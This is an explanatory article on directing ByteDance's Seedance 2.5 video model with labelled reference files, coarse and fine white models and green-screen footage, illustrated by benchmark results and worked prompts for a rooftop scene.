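# Seedance 2.5: directing and editing AI video with references, white models and green-screen footage

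## What Seedance 2.5 is and what its controls are for

Seedance 2.5 is an AI model that generates video clips with sound. It was developed by ByteDance Seed, the research team of the Chinese company behind TikTok and the video editor CapCut. The user writes a prompt describing a shot and can attach pictures, video clips and audio recordings to guide the result. The model returns a clip of up to 30 seconds, with dialogue, sound effects and music if the prompt asks for them. Earlier versions could do much of this in shorter clips. ByteDance presents longer clips and greater control as the main improvements, and aims the model at people working in film, animation and advertising as well as casual users.

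ByteDance previewed Seedance 2.5 on 23 June 2026 at FORCE, the annual conference of its cloud business, Volcano Engine. According to Digital Applied (2026), business customers were then testing the model, and the company hoped for a public launch in early July. It launched on 31 July, first in Jimeng, ByteDance's Chinese app for making images and video, and Doubao Pro, part of its chatbot service, according to ByteDance Seed's announcement, *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Jessie (2026), in *Seedance 2.5 Opens to Developers August 7, With EvoLink Access*, gives 7 August as the day ByteDance opened the API to outside developers, both on Volcano Ark for customers in China and on BytePlus ModelArk, its international developer service. That date comes from EvoLink, which resells access to the model, and not from ByteDance, but *First to Integrate Seedance 2.5!* (2026), from Bidnex,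 another company that builds on the API, gives the same date.

Dreamina (2026), ByteDance's international creation app, announced that Seedance 2.5 would roll out over the week after launch to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. It did not list the United States, though it did for an image model announced in the same post. A 4K version followed on 23 October, and its API opened fully on 16 November, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026).

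### Why a prompt alone is a poor way to direct

Suppose you write a prompt for a shot of a man and a woman on a rooftop at night, with the camera circling them while she steps back towards the edge and he reaches for her arm. A camera operator would ask which way to circle, at what height and how fast. They would also ask who is on the left when the shot opens, and whether the camera is behind the man or the woman when he reaches out, because that determines whether the audience sees her face at the key moment.

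A longer prompt can answer some of this, but paths through space and the timing of three things moving at once are hard to put into words. The model fills any gaps with something plausible, and usually fills them differently each time the same prompt is run. The Chinese technology outlet 字母AI reported in *Seedance 2.5，要给机器人打工了* (2026) that creators would explain the camera in words and, when the explanation was not clear enough, would generate the clip over and over, which took time and money.

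ByteDance's tests of the previous version suggest that written direction is weakest for special camera shots. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) reports scores from 1 to 5 for how closely clips followed the prompt, using a benchmark ByteDance Seed built with people from the media industry. Clips made from text alone averaged 3.43. About 85 per cent of them scored at least 3, which the team counts as usable, and 51 per cent scored at least 4, which it counts as satisfactory. Special camera shots averaged 3.00.

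In clips that started from a given first image, advanced camera movement scored 3.14 for prompt following, and none of the five other models tested did better. Group motion scored 2.88. Interaction between subjects of the same kind, which presumably covers two people on a roof, scored much higher, at 3.91. Based on these scores, the model would probably get the actors' interaction in the rooftop shot right, and is more likely to fail on the camera's path around them. However, the category averages fall on simple fractions such as sevenths and eighths, which suggests that each is based on very few clips, so small differences between them mean little.

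These figures are for 2.0. In its launch post for 2.5, ByteDance Seed still lists two weaknesses: the physical plausibility of complex motion and the stability of scenes where several subjects interact.

### From noise to frames

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which start with noise and remove it in stages to produce a clip.

1. An encoder compresses video into a smaller grid of numbers, the latents, which cover the width, the height and the duration of the clip.
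2. During training, the developers take the latents of a real clip, x, and mix in random noise, ε. One common recipe is x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the noisy mixture and a caption, and training adjusts it until it predicts well which direction leads back to the clean clip.
3. To generate, the program starts from pure noise the size of the whole clip. The network predicts a direction, the program takes a small step that way, and the two repeat this, often some tens of times. Broad shapes and movements tend to settle early and fine texture late.
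4. A decoder turns the finished latents into frames.

The prompt influences every step. A text encoder converts it into vectors, and the network relates each part of the clip to them through an operation called attention. Many systems also make each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference: v = v_without + w(v_with − v_without). A weight w above 1 makes the clip follow the prompt more closely but usually reduces variety and naturalness.

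References can enter the model in a similar way. A reference is an image, video or audio clip that the user supplies to guide a stated aspect of the output. In a common design, an encoder turns the reference into latents, and the network attends to these while it removes noise from the new clip. In this design, the reference influences each prediction, often strongly, but it isn't copied into the frame, so a match isn't guaranteed. The output also depends on the random starting noise, so identical instructions lead to different clips when the noise differs.

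ByteDance repeatedly uses three names for these ways of working in its material. Text-to-video starts from a prompt alone, image-to-video starts from a given first frame, and reference-to-video uses references whose roles are assigned in the prompt.

### Sound and picture together

Older systems generated a silent clip and fitted sound to it afterwards. Joint models remove noise from the picture and the sound at the same time, a method that *Découpage* (2026) describes as "coupled denoising". Each can then influence the other before either is finished. This helps when a sound has to land on the same frame as a small event, such as a cup meeting the table or lips closing on a "b".

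ByteDance's *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) describes one version of this design, in which a single framework handles both picture and sound. The framework is based on MMDiT, a type of transformer network that handles several kinds of data side by side. *OmniVChat* (2026) summarises the framework as a diffusion transformer with two branches and a module that passes information between them.

ByteDance disclosed less about Seedance 2.0. The paper has no section on architecture and is nearly all evaluation. ByteDance Seed states that one "unified" architecture accepts text, images, audio and video and generates sound and picture jointly. The output has two-channel audio that can combine background audio, ambient effects and speech. Text-to-video clips averaged 3.75 out of 5 for synchronisation between sound and picture, compared with 2.91 for version 1.5. The team also reports audio distortion and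 lip-sync errors when several people speak.

ByteDance Seed's launch post, *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026), adds that the architecture is "sparse". This usually means that only part of the network, or only some of its internal connections, is active for any given input, which reduces computation. ByteDance Seed does not specify which of the two it means. The newsletter The Batch, in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, lists 2.0's architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

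Even less is known about the design of Seedance 2.5. ByteDance Seed states that the model builds on the unified architecture of 2.0, but neither the launch post nor the product page gives its size or training data, or explains how a 3D scene or green-screen footage steers the output. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the design how closely the output should follow a control, and have to judge by the clips.

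### The same shot on a film set

Several of the controls are based on how a crew makes an effects shot. Suppose a crew is filming the rooftop scene conventionally, and the roof overlooks a city that does not exist.

Previsualization, or previs, comes first. An artist builds the roof from plain 3D shapes, puts two rough figures on it and animates the camera circling them. The director can then try lenses, speeds and timings before anyone hires a stage. Blocking means deciding where the performers stand and move. On the day of the shoot, an assistant tapes marks to the studio floor, and the actors rehearse with the camera operator until the man reaches for the woman's arm just as the camera comes round to her face. The crew films them on a small piece of real roof in front of a green screen.

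An artist then removes the green by keying, which separates the subject from the background by colour. Keying produces a matte, a greyscale image that records how opaque the subject is at each pixel. White marks the solid parts of the actor and black marks the backdrop. The grey areas in between, such as loose hair, motion blur or a thin sleeve, are difficult to key.

Compositing then combines the separately made layers into one image. For each pixel, the software computes the final colour C = αF + (1 − α)B, where F is the actor's colour, B is the colour of the digital city behind, and α is the matte's value, from 0 to 1. If a pixel in a wisp of hair has α = 0.4, its final colour is 40 per cent hair and 60 per cent city.

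That sum puts the actors in front of the city but doesn't match them to it. Their faces still show the studio lighting, and their coats don't move even if the city is windy. The crew has to plan for this on set, with fans and matching lights, or artists have to correct it later.

### Four controls

Seedance 2.5 offers a control for most of these stages. Users can attach labelled images, clips and recordings as references, up to 50 in one request, and state in the prompt what each is for, such as a face, a costume or a voice. They can also supply a white model, which is a 3D scene without textures, rendered as a plain grey clip much like previs. Seedance then generates a finished picture that should keep the clip's staging and camera. For green-screen footage, the user supplies a performer filmed against green and describes the world to generate around them. To edit an existing clip, called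 the source video, the user names what should change in its picture or sound and can limit the change to a stated range of seconds.

ByteDance also calls the white model a clay render, and its English prompts use both terms.

A compositor keeps the photographed actor and replaces the background. ByteDance Seed advertises that the green-screen control also adapts the movement of clothes and hair, the light on the performer and the rhythm of the walk to the new setting, so the model has to redraw at least part of the performer. The coats on the rooftop could then blow in the wind without a fan on set, but the model could also change the actor's performance.

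### How long a clip can be

Seedance 2.5 can generate up to 30 seconds of video at a time, twice the limit of Seedance 2.0. AdGreetz, an advertising platform that offers the model, lists lengths from 4 to 30 seconds in whole seconds, plus a setting that leaves the length to the model. Thirty seconds is long by current standards. *OmniVChat* gives the same maximum for Wan 3.0 but 15 seconds for the Kling 3.0 series, and Kobsik (2026) puts Google's Gemini Omni Flash at about 10.

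Anything longer requires extension, in which the user gives the model a finished clip and a prompt for what happens next. ByteDance's statements differ on how many times a clip can be extended. The product page, ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.5*, offers "the option to extend twice", while the launch post describes "multi-round" extension and videos that last several minutes. The sample prompt in the launch post is for another 30 seconds, and at that rate two extensions would make a video of only 90 seconds. The limit may vary between ByteDance's products, but neither page explains the difference. Jessie advises developers to check which extension settings their service exposes, which is also worth doing before planning a sequence longer than 90 seconds.

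ByteDance Seed found that extending videos was Seedance 2.0's weakest task with references. The model averaged 1.93 out of 3 for following instructions, and 32 per cent of its clips earned full marks. Google's Veo 3.1, which can extend only videos that it generated itself, averaged 2.78, and 89 per cent of its clips earned full marks. Seedance 2.0 scored 2.88 on continuing a story, which was a separate task, although colours drifted and characters sometimes vanished or appeared twice. ByteDance Seed claims better continuity for 2.5, but its launch post gives no comparable scores. Until such scores exist, it is safer to plan scenes that fit into a single 30-second generation.

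## Choosing references and telling the model what each is for

A photograph shows an actor's face far more precisely than a description can. It also contains a background, a pose, a light source and sometimes other people. Nothing in the file shows which of these the user wants, so the model may copy details the user doesn't want. When a request includes several files, the model can also give a face to the wrong character. Users can reduce both risks by uploading only the references a shot needs and stating in the prompt what each one is for.

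### How many files to use

*How To Use Seedance 2.5*, from ByteDance's business-facing subsidiary BytePlus (2026), has the most detailed instructions. BytePlus sets a limit for each type of file and recommends staying well below it.

| Type | Limit | Recommended | Possible, but less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 30, each up to 4K | 1 to 8 different subjects | 9 to 12 subjects |
| Videos | 10, together at most 30 seconds | 1 to 5 subjects, 5 to 10 seconds each | 6 to 10 subjects |
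| Audio | 10, together at most 30 seconds | Only recordings the clip needs | 6 to 10 subjects |

The recommended ranges count subjects, meaning separate people, products or props, rather than files. Eight characters with pictures from three sides each would take 24 images and still fall within the range. Video is more limited, because five 10-second clips would exceed the 30 seconds available. Five clips can average six seconds each, while ten can average only three, which is shorter than BytePlus recommends. BytePlus says the ranges give more stable results, but provides no measurements to support this.

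The length of the prompt may become a problem sooner than the number of files. Cloudflare, which offers the model through its API, allows the same numbers of images, videos and recordings, but a preview of its documentation lists a limit of 2,000 characters for the prompt. With 50 files, that would leave 40 characters to explain each one, with no room to describe the action.

These limits are much higher than those of the previous version, which accepted 9 images, 3 video clips and 3 audio clips. ByteDance Seed evaluated that version on four groups of tasks. Reference tasks took a subject, movement, visual effect or style from a file. Editing tasks changed the subject, style, scene or sound of a clip, and extension tasks continued a clip forwards or backwards in time. Combination tasks paired these, for example by replacing a person in a video with someone from a photograph. *Seedance 2.0*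 lists consistency across several subjects among the remaining weaknesses, and a higher file limit does not by itself fix this.

### Giving each file a role

BytePlus recommends building the prompt in this order:

1. Name every subject and tie the name to a file. The prompt refers to files by labels such as @Image 1 or @Audio 2, and each person, product and prop gets its own sentence. BytePlus advises against assigning images 1 to 4 to four characters "respectively", because the sentence does not state which image belongs to whom. A name printed on the picture is not enough either.
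2. State what to take from the file and what to ignore. A portrait might supply the face, hair and clothes but not the room behind them. A picture of a room might supply the layout and light but not the people in it.
3. Group these assignments by type, with characters first, then props, locations, and finally movement and sound. The groups also record who owns each prop, and that the characters must not exchange faces, clothes or lines.
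4. Write a short profile of any character who appears in several scenes and has several files. The profile lists the character's pictures, props, locations and movements, and anything the character should never wear or carry.
5. For each scene, list the references it uses, describe one main event, and state what the viewer should see at the end, such as where a prop is lying.

Each scene has its own list because a character with a file may not belong in every scene. Without the list, the model may put the whole cast and all the props on screen together.

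Video references need less description than image references. When a clip already shows the right movement, camera work and order of events, BytePlus recommends naming the qualities to copy and leaving the action out of the prompt, since describing it again may contradict the clip. A white model is an exception because it shows the movement but not what the characters or setting look like.

A recording can supply a voice, particular words, background noise or music, so the prompt should state which. Dialogue goes in curly brackets. If the line is not in Chinese, the user should name the language first, because the model sometimes speaks English text in Chinese. BytePlus reserves angle brackets for sound effects, but its examples also put them around the names of characters and props. Writing those names without brackets avoids the confusion, and BytePlus accepts prompts written entirely in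 ordinary language.

Images can also set what appears at particular moments in the clip. The user can name one image as the first frame and another as the last, and still add portraits of the characters. The two frames should have the same aspect ratio, since the clip takes its aspect ratio from the first and may stretch the last. More images can show the stages of an action between them. A storyboard on a single sheet can give the order of the shots and their rough composition. BytePlus suggests no more than 15 panels, drawn simply and with little text. The model can usually match separate images more easily than a grid.

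### A scene with five references

Suppose the woman in the rooftop scene is named Ines, the man is named Daniel, and she has a violin case. The user has four photographs and a recording. The photographs show Ines in a yellow raincoat in a photographer's studio, Daniel in a crowded café, the violin case in a shop window, and the roof at midday with two workers on it. In the recording, the actress who plays Ines reads a news item while traffic passes outside.

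A hurried prompt might be:

> @Images 1 to 4 show the actors, the violin case and the roof. @Audio 1 is the voice. They argue on the roof at night. She steps back and he reaches for her arm.

This does not state which actor is in which picture, whose voice is on the recording or who carries the case. The model could also use the café customers, the workers and the midday sun, and Ines could start reading the news. A repaired version gives every file a role:

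> Characters
>
> Ines is the woman in @Image 1. Take her face, hair and yellow raincoat. Ignore the studio behind her.
>
> Daniel is the man in @Image 2. Take his face, beard and grey suit. Ignore the café and its customers.
>
> Never exchange their faces, clothes or lines.
>
> Prop
>
> The violin case is in @Image 3. Take its shape, red leather and brass locks. Ignore the shop window. There is only one case, and it belongs to Ines.
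>
> Location
>
> The roof is in @Image 4. Take the layout, brick parapet and water tank. Ignore the daylight and the two workers.
>
> Voice
>
> @Audio 1 gives the sound of Ines's voice. Ignore its words and the traffic noise.
>
> Scene 1. Use Ines, the violin case and the roof. It is night. Ines walks to the parapet and sets the case down beside it. End with Ines alone, facing the city.
>
> Scene 2. Use Ines, Daniel, the violin case, the roof and @Audio 1. Daniel comes in from the right. Ines turns, steps back towards the edge and says quietly in British English: {You're too late.} Daniel reaches for her arm. End with his hand on her sleeve and the case still by the parapet.

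The repaired prompt uses about 1,100 characters for only five files, more than half of Cloudflare's limit. It leaves out the camera's path around the pair, which a white model can set more precisely than another sentence could.

### Typical failures

If you upload several pictures of one object, the model can generate several copies of it. *MultiRef-Compass* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "identity splitting" when it happens to a person or other subject. In the rooftop scene, a second violin case might stand by the parapet, or a second Ines might appear behind the first. You can check for this by counting the people and important objects in every shot. To fix it, BytePlus recommends labelling each picture as the front, side or back of the same object, then stating that the clip contains only one. If more than five subjects need several views, BytePlus also recommends uploading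 each view as a separate image, because collages are usually less stable.

Swapped identities are easier to miss because the user supplied every face on screen. Daniel's face might appear above the yellow raincoat, or Daniel might speak Ines's line. Sometimes only one feature transfers, as when Daniel's suit turns yellow. Zhang and colleagues call this attribute leakage. It helps to compare each character with their reference at the start and end of the clip and after every cut, then watch again to check who is speaking. If the prompt assigned both actors in one sentence, rewriting that sentence is the first fix to try.

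If the background of a reference picture leaks into the video, café tables might appear on the roof, or a worker at the edge of the frame. The leak can also affect only the light, putting noon shadows in a night scene. The prompt can exclude the unwanted parts, as in the example, or the user can crop the picture before uploading it, which removes the café altogether.

In other cases the subject looks right but does not belong in the scene, because the model has copied the photograph's pose and lighting along with the face. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary similarity measures give this kind of copying high scores. Their own measure multiplies the subject's similarity to its reference by a factor between 0 and 1 for how naturally the subject fits the scene. With this correction, the open-source model SkyReels-V3, which had pasted a reference image straight into a clip, fell from fifth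 to last among eight models.

Some errors appear only when the viewer compares shots. *DramaChain Bench* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows a series of generated pictures that are each acceptable alone, but the characters change from shot to shot. Scenes and props need checking as carefully as characters. In the paper's tests of complete episodes from six video models, human annotators gave an average of 2.55 out of 5 for keeping characters the same between shots and 2.53 for scenes and props.

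### How well the models keep references apart

Zhang and colleagues tested Seedance 2.0 and seven other models, but not Seedance 2.5. Their benchmark has 350 samples. Some show one person from several angles, and others combine people, objects and places. The main comparison uses 300 of the samples, each with three reference images. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored most aspects of the clips on a scale of 1 to 5.

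Seedance 2.0 scored highest for binding, which means giving each subject the right identity, features, actions and voice, with 4.64. It also tied for first in preserving details, with 4.85. Several of the researchers work on Kling, a competing model that scored 4.52 for binding, so loyalty to their own product does not explain Seedance's lead. Safety filters reduced the number of Seedance samples to 282.

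Many clips can contain a visible mistake even when the average score is as high as 4.64, and three images are a small set. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models followed their references less closely as the combinations became more complex, so a user with a cast of eight should not expect the same scores.

### Why a whole shot fails more often than its parts

*Neural Rendering Compiler* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Seedance 2.5 and counted how often a clip met every requirement of its task. The benchmark, VComBench, has 380 tasks, 221 with three requirements and 159 with six. The requirements include the number of objects, who does what, the order of events and the movement of the camera. One task describes a fight in underwater ruins, where each of four heroes has a particular appearance and five actions have to happen in order.

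The researchers used the official API to make silent clips of 5 or 10 seconds at 720p. They then gave still frames from each clip to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, which answered one to three yes-or-no questions about each requirement. A requirement passed only if every answer was yes. These are the results for Seedance 2.5 with the original prompts:

| Input | Tasks judged | Requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
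|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 124 of 128 | 67.6% | 25.8% |
| First frame | 99 of 113 | 71.7% | 33.3% |
| References | 82 of 139 | 66.1% | 20.7% |

With references, the model met about two thirds of the requirements but completed only 17 of the 82 tasks.

Arithmetic explains most of that gap. If the model has a 66.1 per cent chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, it will meet all the requirements of a three-requirement task about 29 per cent of the time (0.661³) and of a six-requirement task about 8 per cent of the time (0.661⁶). Weighted by the number of each kind of task in the whole benchmark, these average about 20 per cent, almost exactly the observed result. The match is probably partly luck, since the 82 judged tasks may have a different mix and requirements affect one another in practice.

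Zhu and colleagues' tests of single requirements also support this. With references, Seedance 2.5 succeeded in 65 per cent of 273 trials. The single tests and the full tasks were not equally difficult, but the results show no sign that combining requirements makes each one much harder. A crowded prompt mostly fails because it gives the model more things to get wrong. If the rooftop shot can do without the violin case, leaving it out should improve the shot's chances of success.

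The 20.7 per cent is a share of different tasks, some of which may work nearly every time and others never, so it doesn't mean that one in five attempts at the same shot will succeed.

The figure is also uncertain, because with a sample of 82 tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 31 per cent. Seedance produced no fully judged clip for the other 57 of the 139 reference tasks, apparently mostly because ByteDance's content moderation refused the requests, and those tasks may have been easier or harder than the rest. The automatic judge was given 8 to 24 small frames from each clip, and the researchers counted unclear cases as failures. In an earlier check on a different model, the judge's verdicts matched people's on 255 of 286 requirements. In 23 of the 31 mismatches, the judge rejected what a person had accepted, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than reported.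 The clips were silent, so the test gives no evidence about voices.

Zhu and colleagues tested a method similar to BytePlus's procedure. Their software rewrites the parts of a prompt that a particular model tends to get wrong, for instance by clarifying which feature belongs to which character. It can also add material, such as a generated reference image. Rewriting alone raised the share of completed reference tasks to 25.9 per cent, and adding material as well raised it to 28.9 per cent. These are gains of four and seven tasks out of roughly 80, which could be due to chance, though both are in the direction BytePlus would predict.

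In the underwater fight, an additional reference image gave the four heroes the right appearance, but the five actions still happened in the wrong order. A picture can show the model what a character looks like, but it contains very little information about the order of events.

### Longer sequences, and a comparison with 2.0

VComBench's clips last no more than 10 seconds, so they cannot show whether references keep a longer story consistent. Shi and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, built a benchmark for short-drama production. Their software turns a script into a storyboard, then pictures, separate shots and a finished drama, and they score the result of each stage out of 5.

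A comparison of Seedance 2.5 with 2.0 covered 39 pairs of shots, 14 pairs of episodes and 10 pairs of short dramas. All were animated and used several references with no fixed first frame. Version 2.5 scored slightly lower on single shots but higher on episodes and short dramas. Its score for synchronisation between sound and picture fell by 0.658, and its scores for smoothness of motion and plausibility of camera movement also fell. Its score for consistency of style between shots rose by 1.143.

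An automatic judge produced all these scores, and the evidence for the gain is better than the evidence for the losses. Shi and colleagues compared the judge with three human annotators on clips from other models. For style between shots, its scores correlated at 0.31 with the annotators' average, about the same as the 0.30 between one annotator and the others. For synchronisation, the judge's correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.45 among the annotators, and its average score was 1.49, compared with their 3.15. The judge was also unreliable for smooth motion and camera movement. The fall in these scores may therefore have little to do with what a viewer would notice.

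Shot length is another reason for caution. Shi and colleagues note that the longer shots from 2.5 can contain four internal cuts, so a single shot often had more chances to go wrong.

References can conflict with the action in a shot. In one scene from an animated romance, a woman and a man each speak a line. The request included ten reference sheets, but the prompt named only four. One of those four showed the woman from behind, and the prompt placed the man in profile in a doorway, so neither speaker's mouth was clearly visible. Seedance 2.5 scored 1 for synchronisation on this shot, while 2.0 scored 5. Shi and colleagues suggest that the newer version follows prompts more literally, including their contradictions. If they are right, users of 2.5 need to be more careful that both a speaking character's reference and the shot itself show the character's face.

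The benchmark can also help a little in choosing between references and fixed frames. Across the video models tested, clips made from references averaged 4.09 for camera movement, compared with 3.30 for clips made from a first and last frame. Clips made from a storyboard grid averaged 3.82 for camera movement but kept a character's appearance best, scoring 3.67 against 3.45 for references and 3.29 for first and last frames. These averages are a rough guide, because some models ran with only one type of input and the automatic judge was weak on camera movement. The camera scores are consistent with how the inputs work, though, since a first and last frame determine where the camera starts and stops, while a portrait and a picture of a roof leave it free to move.

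## Directing a shot with a white model

References that leave the camera free are useful when the shot can be left to the model. A director who has already chosen the shot can use a white model instead. The director stages the scene and sets the camera in a 3D program, then gives Seedance 2.5 the grey clip as a reference.

### What a grey clip fixes

The instruction "the camera moves in on her" leaves out the starting distance, the final distance, the speed and the lens. In a 3D program each of these is a number, and together they determine how large she appears. A person of height h, at distance d from a camera with a vertical angle of view θ, fills this share of the frame's height:

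h / (2d × tan(θ/2))

With a vertical angle of view of 30 degrees, a woman 1.7 metres tall fills about 53 per cent of the frame's height from 6 metres away. From 3 metres she would fill 106 per cent, so she no longer fits in the frame. A grey clip shows her size in each frame more precisely than the term "medium shot", which covers a range of sizes.

The same applies to positions. Each frame shows who stands on the left, how far apart two people are and whether one covers the other's face. A 10-second clip at 24 frames per second contains 240 of these arrangements, in order. If the camera jumps to a new position between two frames, the clip also shows when the cut happens and what the picture looks like before and after it.

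Overlapping movements are especially awkward to describe. *FilmFlow* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between circling a subject and then moving closer, circling while moving closer, and starting to move closer shortly before the circle ends. Its software plans camera moves by giving each of 22 basic operations its own start and end time, then combining the changes frame by frame. An animator does much the same by hand with overlapping keyframes, and the exported clip contains the combined movement.

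A grey clip does not fix absolute size. A figure twice as tall and twice as far from the camera produces the same picture, so a grey box could be a matchbox or a lorry. *MAVE* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in rebuilding 3D scenes from film shots. The footage showed a person's outline but not their height, so the software had to estimate the height from the floor under their feet or assume a likely one. A Seedance prompt can make the sizes clear by naming what each shape is.

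### Coarse or fine

BytePlus, in *How To Use Seedance 2.5*, divides white models into coarse and fine and recommends deciding between them before writing the prompt.

| | Coarse white model | Fine white model |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Simple shapes such as cylinders and boxes | Complete models of characters, props or sets |
| What it passes on | Paths, positions, entrances and exits, camera movement and cuts. It can also set changes of light and the rhythm of the sound. | Movement, layout, camera and cuts, plus the structure of the objects |
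| What the prompt and images must supply | What each shape stands for, its appearance, the action, the setting, the style and any new sound | Materials, colours, surface details, the setting, the style and any new sound |

The choice depends on whether the modelled shapes should remain in the finished picture. ByteDance Seed published an example close to each type, although it does not label them coarse and fine. In the picture-book flight, a child's fantasy passes through clouds, an ocean and outer space before ending in a bedroom, where a father tucks in a blanket and the book closes. The prompt specifies that the camera movement, pacing, changes of shot size, paths and positions come from the white model, and that the characters, scenery, materials and light come from an image. It also retells the story in order, because a grey shape gliding through empty space could represent a manta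 ray or many other things.

The car-assembly prompt takes more from the white model, including the car's structure, the position of each part, the order of assembly and the path each part follows. The reference image supplies only materials, light, colour, reflections and atmosphere. A car company would probably reject an advertisement that changed the car's design.

*Motion and performance transfer*, a guide by Runware, which sells access to Seedance, gives a simpler example of the fine type. A camera circles a grey armchair once, and a product photograph supplies the tan leather and walnut legs. Runware reports that the finished chair follows the grey one "frame for frame", but gives no measurements. This is also a very easy test, because a single rigid object on an empty stage has no limbs to animate and nothing around it that Seedance could confuse it with.

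A coarse white model is usually safer for actors. If their faces and builds come from photographs, a detailed grey body with different proportions would conflict with them. A fine white model makes most sense when an accurate 3D model already exists, as it often does for cars and furniture.

### From the 3D program to the finished clip

The instructions below come mainly from BytePlus and Runware. Some details in the first two steps come from Zhu and colleagues' rules for software that builds white models automatically. They wrote those rules for two other video models, MiniMax H3 and Wan, so the exact numbers are only a starting point for Seedance.

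1. Stage the scene to scale, with only the objects the shot needs. Zhu and colleagues forbid decorative scenery because the video model tends to copy it. They also give each object its own shade of grey and make the main subjects together span at least a third of the frame's height.
2. Animate the figures and the camera. It helps to fix three to six key moments first and fill in the movement between them. Zhu and colleagues' rules require camera moves to be large enough to notice, with pans of at least 25 degrees and travel of at least 3 metres. The scene also needs a few fixed objects, because a camera gliding over a bare grey floor barely changes the picture.
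3. Remove path lines, coordinate axes, animation controls and camera outlines. The video model has no way of knowing that a thin line is a production aid and not a wire.
4. Render the clip at the length and aspect ratio of the finished shot. Runware warns that a landscape reference and a portrait output pull the model towards two different compositions. Rendering at 24 frames per second, the rate of the Seedance clips in Zhu and colleagues' tests, makes the later comparison easier. The lighting should be even, since blur and darkness hide the movement.
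5. Map every shape to a subject in the prompt, with one statement for each. Neither of ByteDance Seed's two examples does this, but BytePlus recommends it for coarse white models, where the shapes cannot identify themselves.
6. Attach images for the appearance of the characters, props and setting. Without them, according to Runware, the model invents new faces and clothes each time.
7. Generate the clip with the white model attached as a reference video. Runware's service has a separate input for editing, which is meant to preserve the pixels of the original. Grey pixels are the last thing a user wants to preserve here.
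8. Compare the result with the white model, side by side or with one laid over the other at half opacity. Check the key moments, the size of the figures, the path of the camera and the cuts.

If the staging is right but the surfaces are wrong, it makes sense to change the images or the prompt and keep the white model as it is. If the staging is wrong in several attempts, simplifying the white model may help. A single bad clip is weak evidence of either problem, since results vary from run to run.

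Software can do some of the 3D work. If the 3D scene already exists, FilmFlow plans a camera path from a written instruction or an example video in a little over two minutes on average. MAVE rebuilds a film shot as an editable scene in the 3D program Blender. The user can then move the camera or change a character's path and render a new white model.

Chang and colleagues tested MAVE on 50 film shots. With a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each shot took about 11 minutes and cost about 5 cents. The rebuilt camera's rotation between any two compared frames was always within 15 degrees of the reference, and its direction of travel was within 15 degrees in 84 per cent of comparisons. MAVE was less accurate with people. The outlines of the rebuilt figures overlapped those in the films by only 0.48 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. A shot borrowed this way will probably need more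 correction to the figures than to the camera.

### The rooftop shot, worked through

The rooftop scene from the previous section still needs a camera path. The audience should see Ines's face when Daniel takes hold of her sleeve, so the camera has to be behind Daniel by then. A single 10-second shot can do this with a coarse white model. The shot omits the violin case for simplicity.

The parapet is a long, low block. Ines is a cylinder 1.7 metres tall, standing 2 metres from it, and Daniel is a taller box. A drum at the back of the roof represents the water tank, with a small cube on top for a floodlight. The camera starts 6 metres from Ines at chest height, pointing along the parapet, with the city on the left of the frame and the rest of the roof on the right. The camera's vertical angle of view is 30 degrees.

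| Seconds | Figures | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Ines faces the city. Daniel enters from the right and stops 1 metre behind her. | Still |
| 3–5 | Ines turns to face Daniel. | Starts to circle to its right |
| 5–7 | Ines steps back 80 centimetres towards the parapet and speaks. | Keeps circling and starts to move in |
| 7–8 | Daniel steps forward and takes her sleeve. | Stops circling after 50 degrees, keeps moving in |
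| 8–10 | Both stand still. | Still, about 3 metres from Ines |

The circle and the move towards Ines overlap from 5 to 7 seconds. The cylinder cannot visibly turn round or speak, and neither figure has arms, so the prompt has to describe the turn, the speech and any arm movements. The request includes the white model as @Video 1, the portraits as @Images 1 and 2, the photograph of the roof as @Image 3 and the voice recording as @Audio 1.

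> @Video 1 is a coarse white model. Take only the paths and positions of the two figures, the camera's position, path and speed, and the timing. Ignore its grey surfaces, simple shapes and empty background.
>
> The short cylinder is Ines. The tall box is Daniel. The long, low block is the brick parapet. The drum is the water tank, and the small cube on it is a floodlight.
>
> @Image 1 gives Ines's face, hair and yellow raincoat. Ignore the studio.
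>
> @Image 2 gives Daniel's face, beard and grey suit. Ignore the café and its customers.
>
> @Image 3 gives the look of the roof, parapet and water tank. Ignore the daylight and the two workers.
>
> @Audio 1 gives the sound of Ines's voice. Ignore its words and the traffic noise.
>
> It is night, and a lit city lies beyond the parapet. The floodlight is the main light.
>
> 0–3 seconds: Ines stands facing the city. Daniel walks in from the right and stops behind her.
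>
> 3–5 seconds: Ines turns to face him.
>
> 5–7 seconds: She steps back towards the parapet and says quietly in British English: {You're too late.}
>
> 7–8 seconds: Daniel steps forward and takes hold of her sleeve.
>
> 8–10 seconds: Neither moves. His hand stays on her sleeve.
>
> Keep the paths, positions, camera movement and timing of @Video 1. Make it one continuous shot with no cuts, in a photorealistic film style. Both people walk naturally, with moving arms and legs. The sound is light wind, footsteps and distant traffic, with no music.

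This prompt is about 1,400 characters long, which is within Cloudflare's limit of 2,000. BytePlus's template uses "coarse blockout reference" where this prompt uses "coarse white model", and it may be worth trying both.

The times in the prompt must match the white model, or Seedance receives two different schedules. Even then, BytePlus describes time ranges as approximate allotments for events and warns that an action may fall slightly before or after a boundary. If a cut or gesture has to land on an exact frame, BytePlus recommends finishing the timing in an editing program.

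You can check the shot against the staging. Ines should fill about half the height of the first frame. The water tank should exit the frame on the right by 5 seconds. If it is still visible then, the camera has circled too little or too late. At 8 seconds, Ines should be on the left, visible from about the knees up, with her face clear of Daniel's shoulder.

### Whether light follows the geometry

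ByteDance Seed claims that Seedance 2.5 uses the spatial information in a white model to produce physically realistic lighting, including the light's direction, colour temperature and intensity, and how shadows fall.

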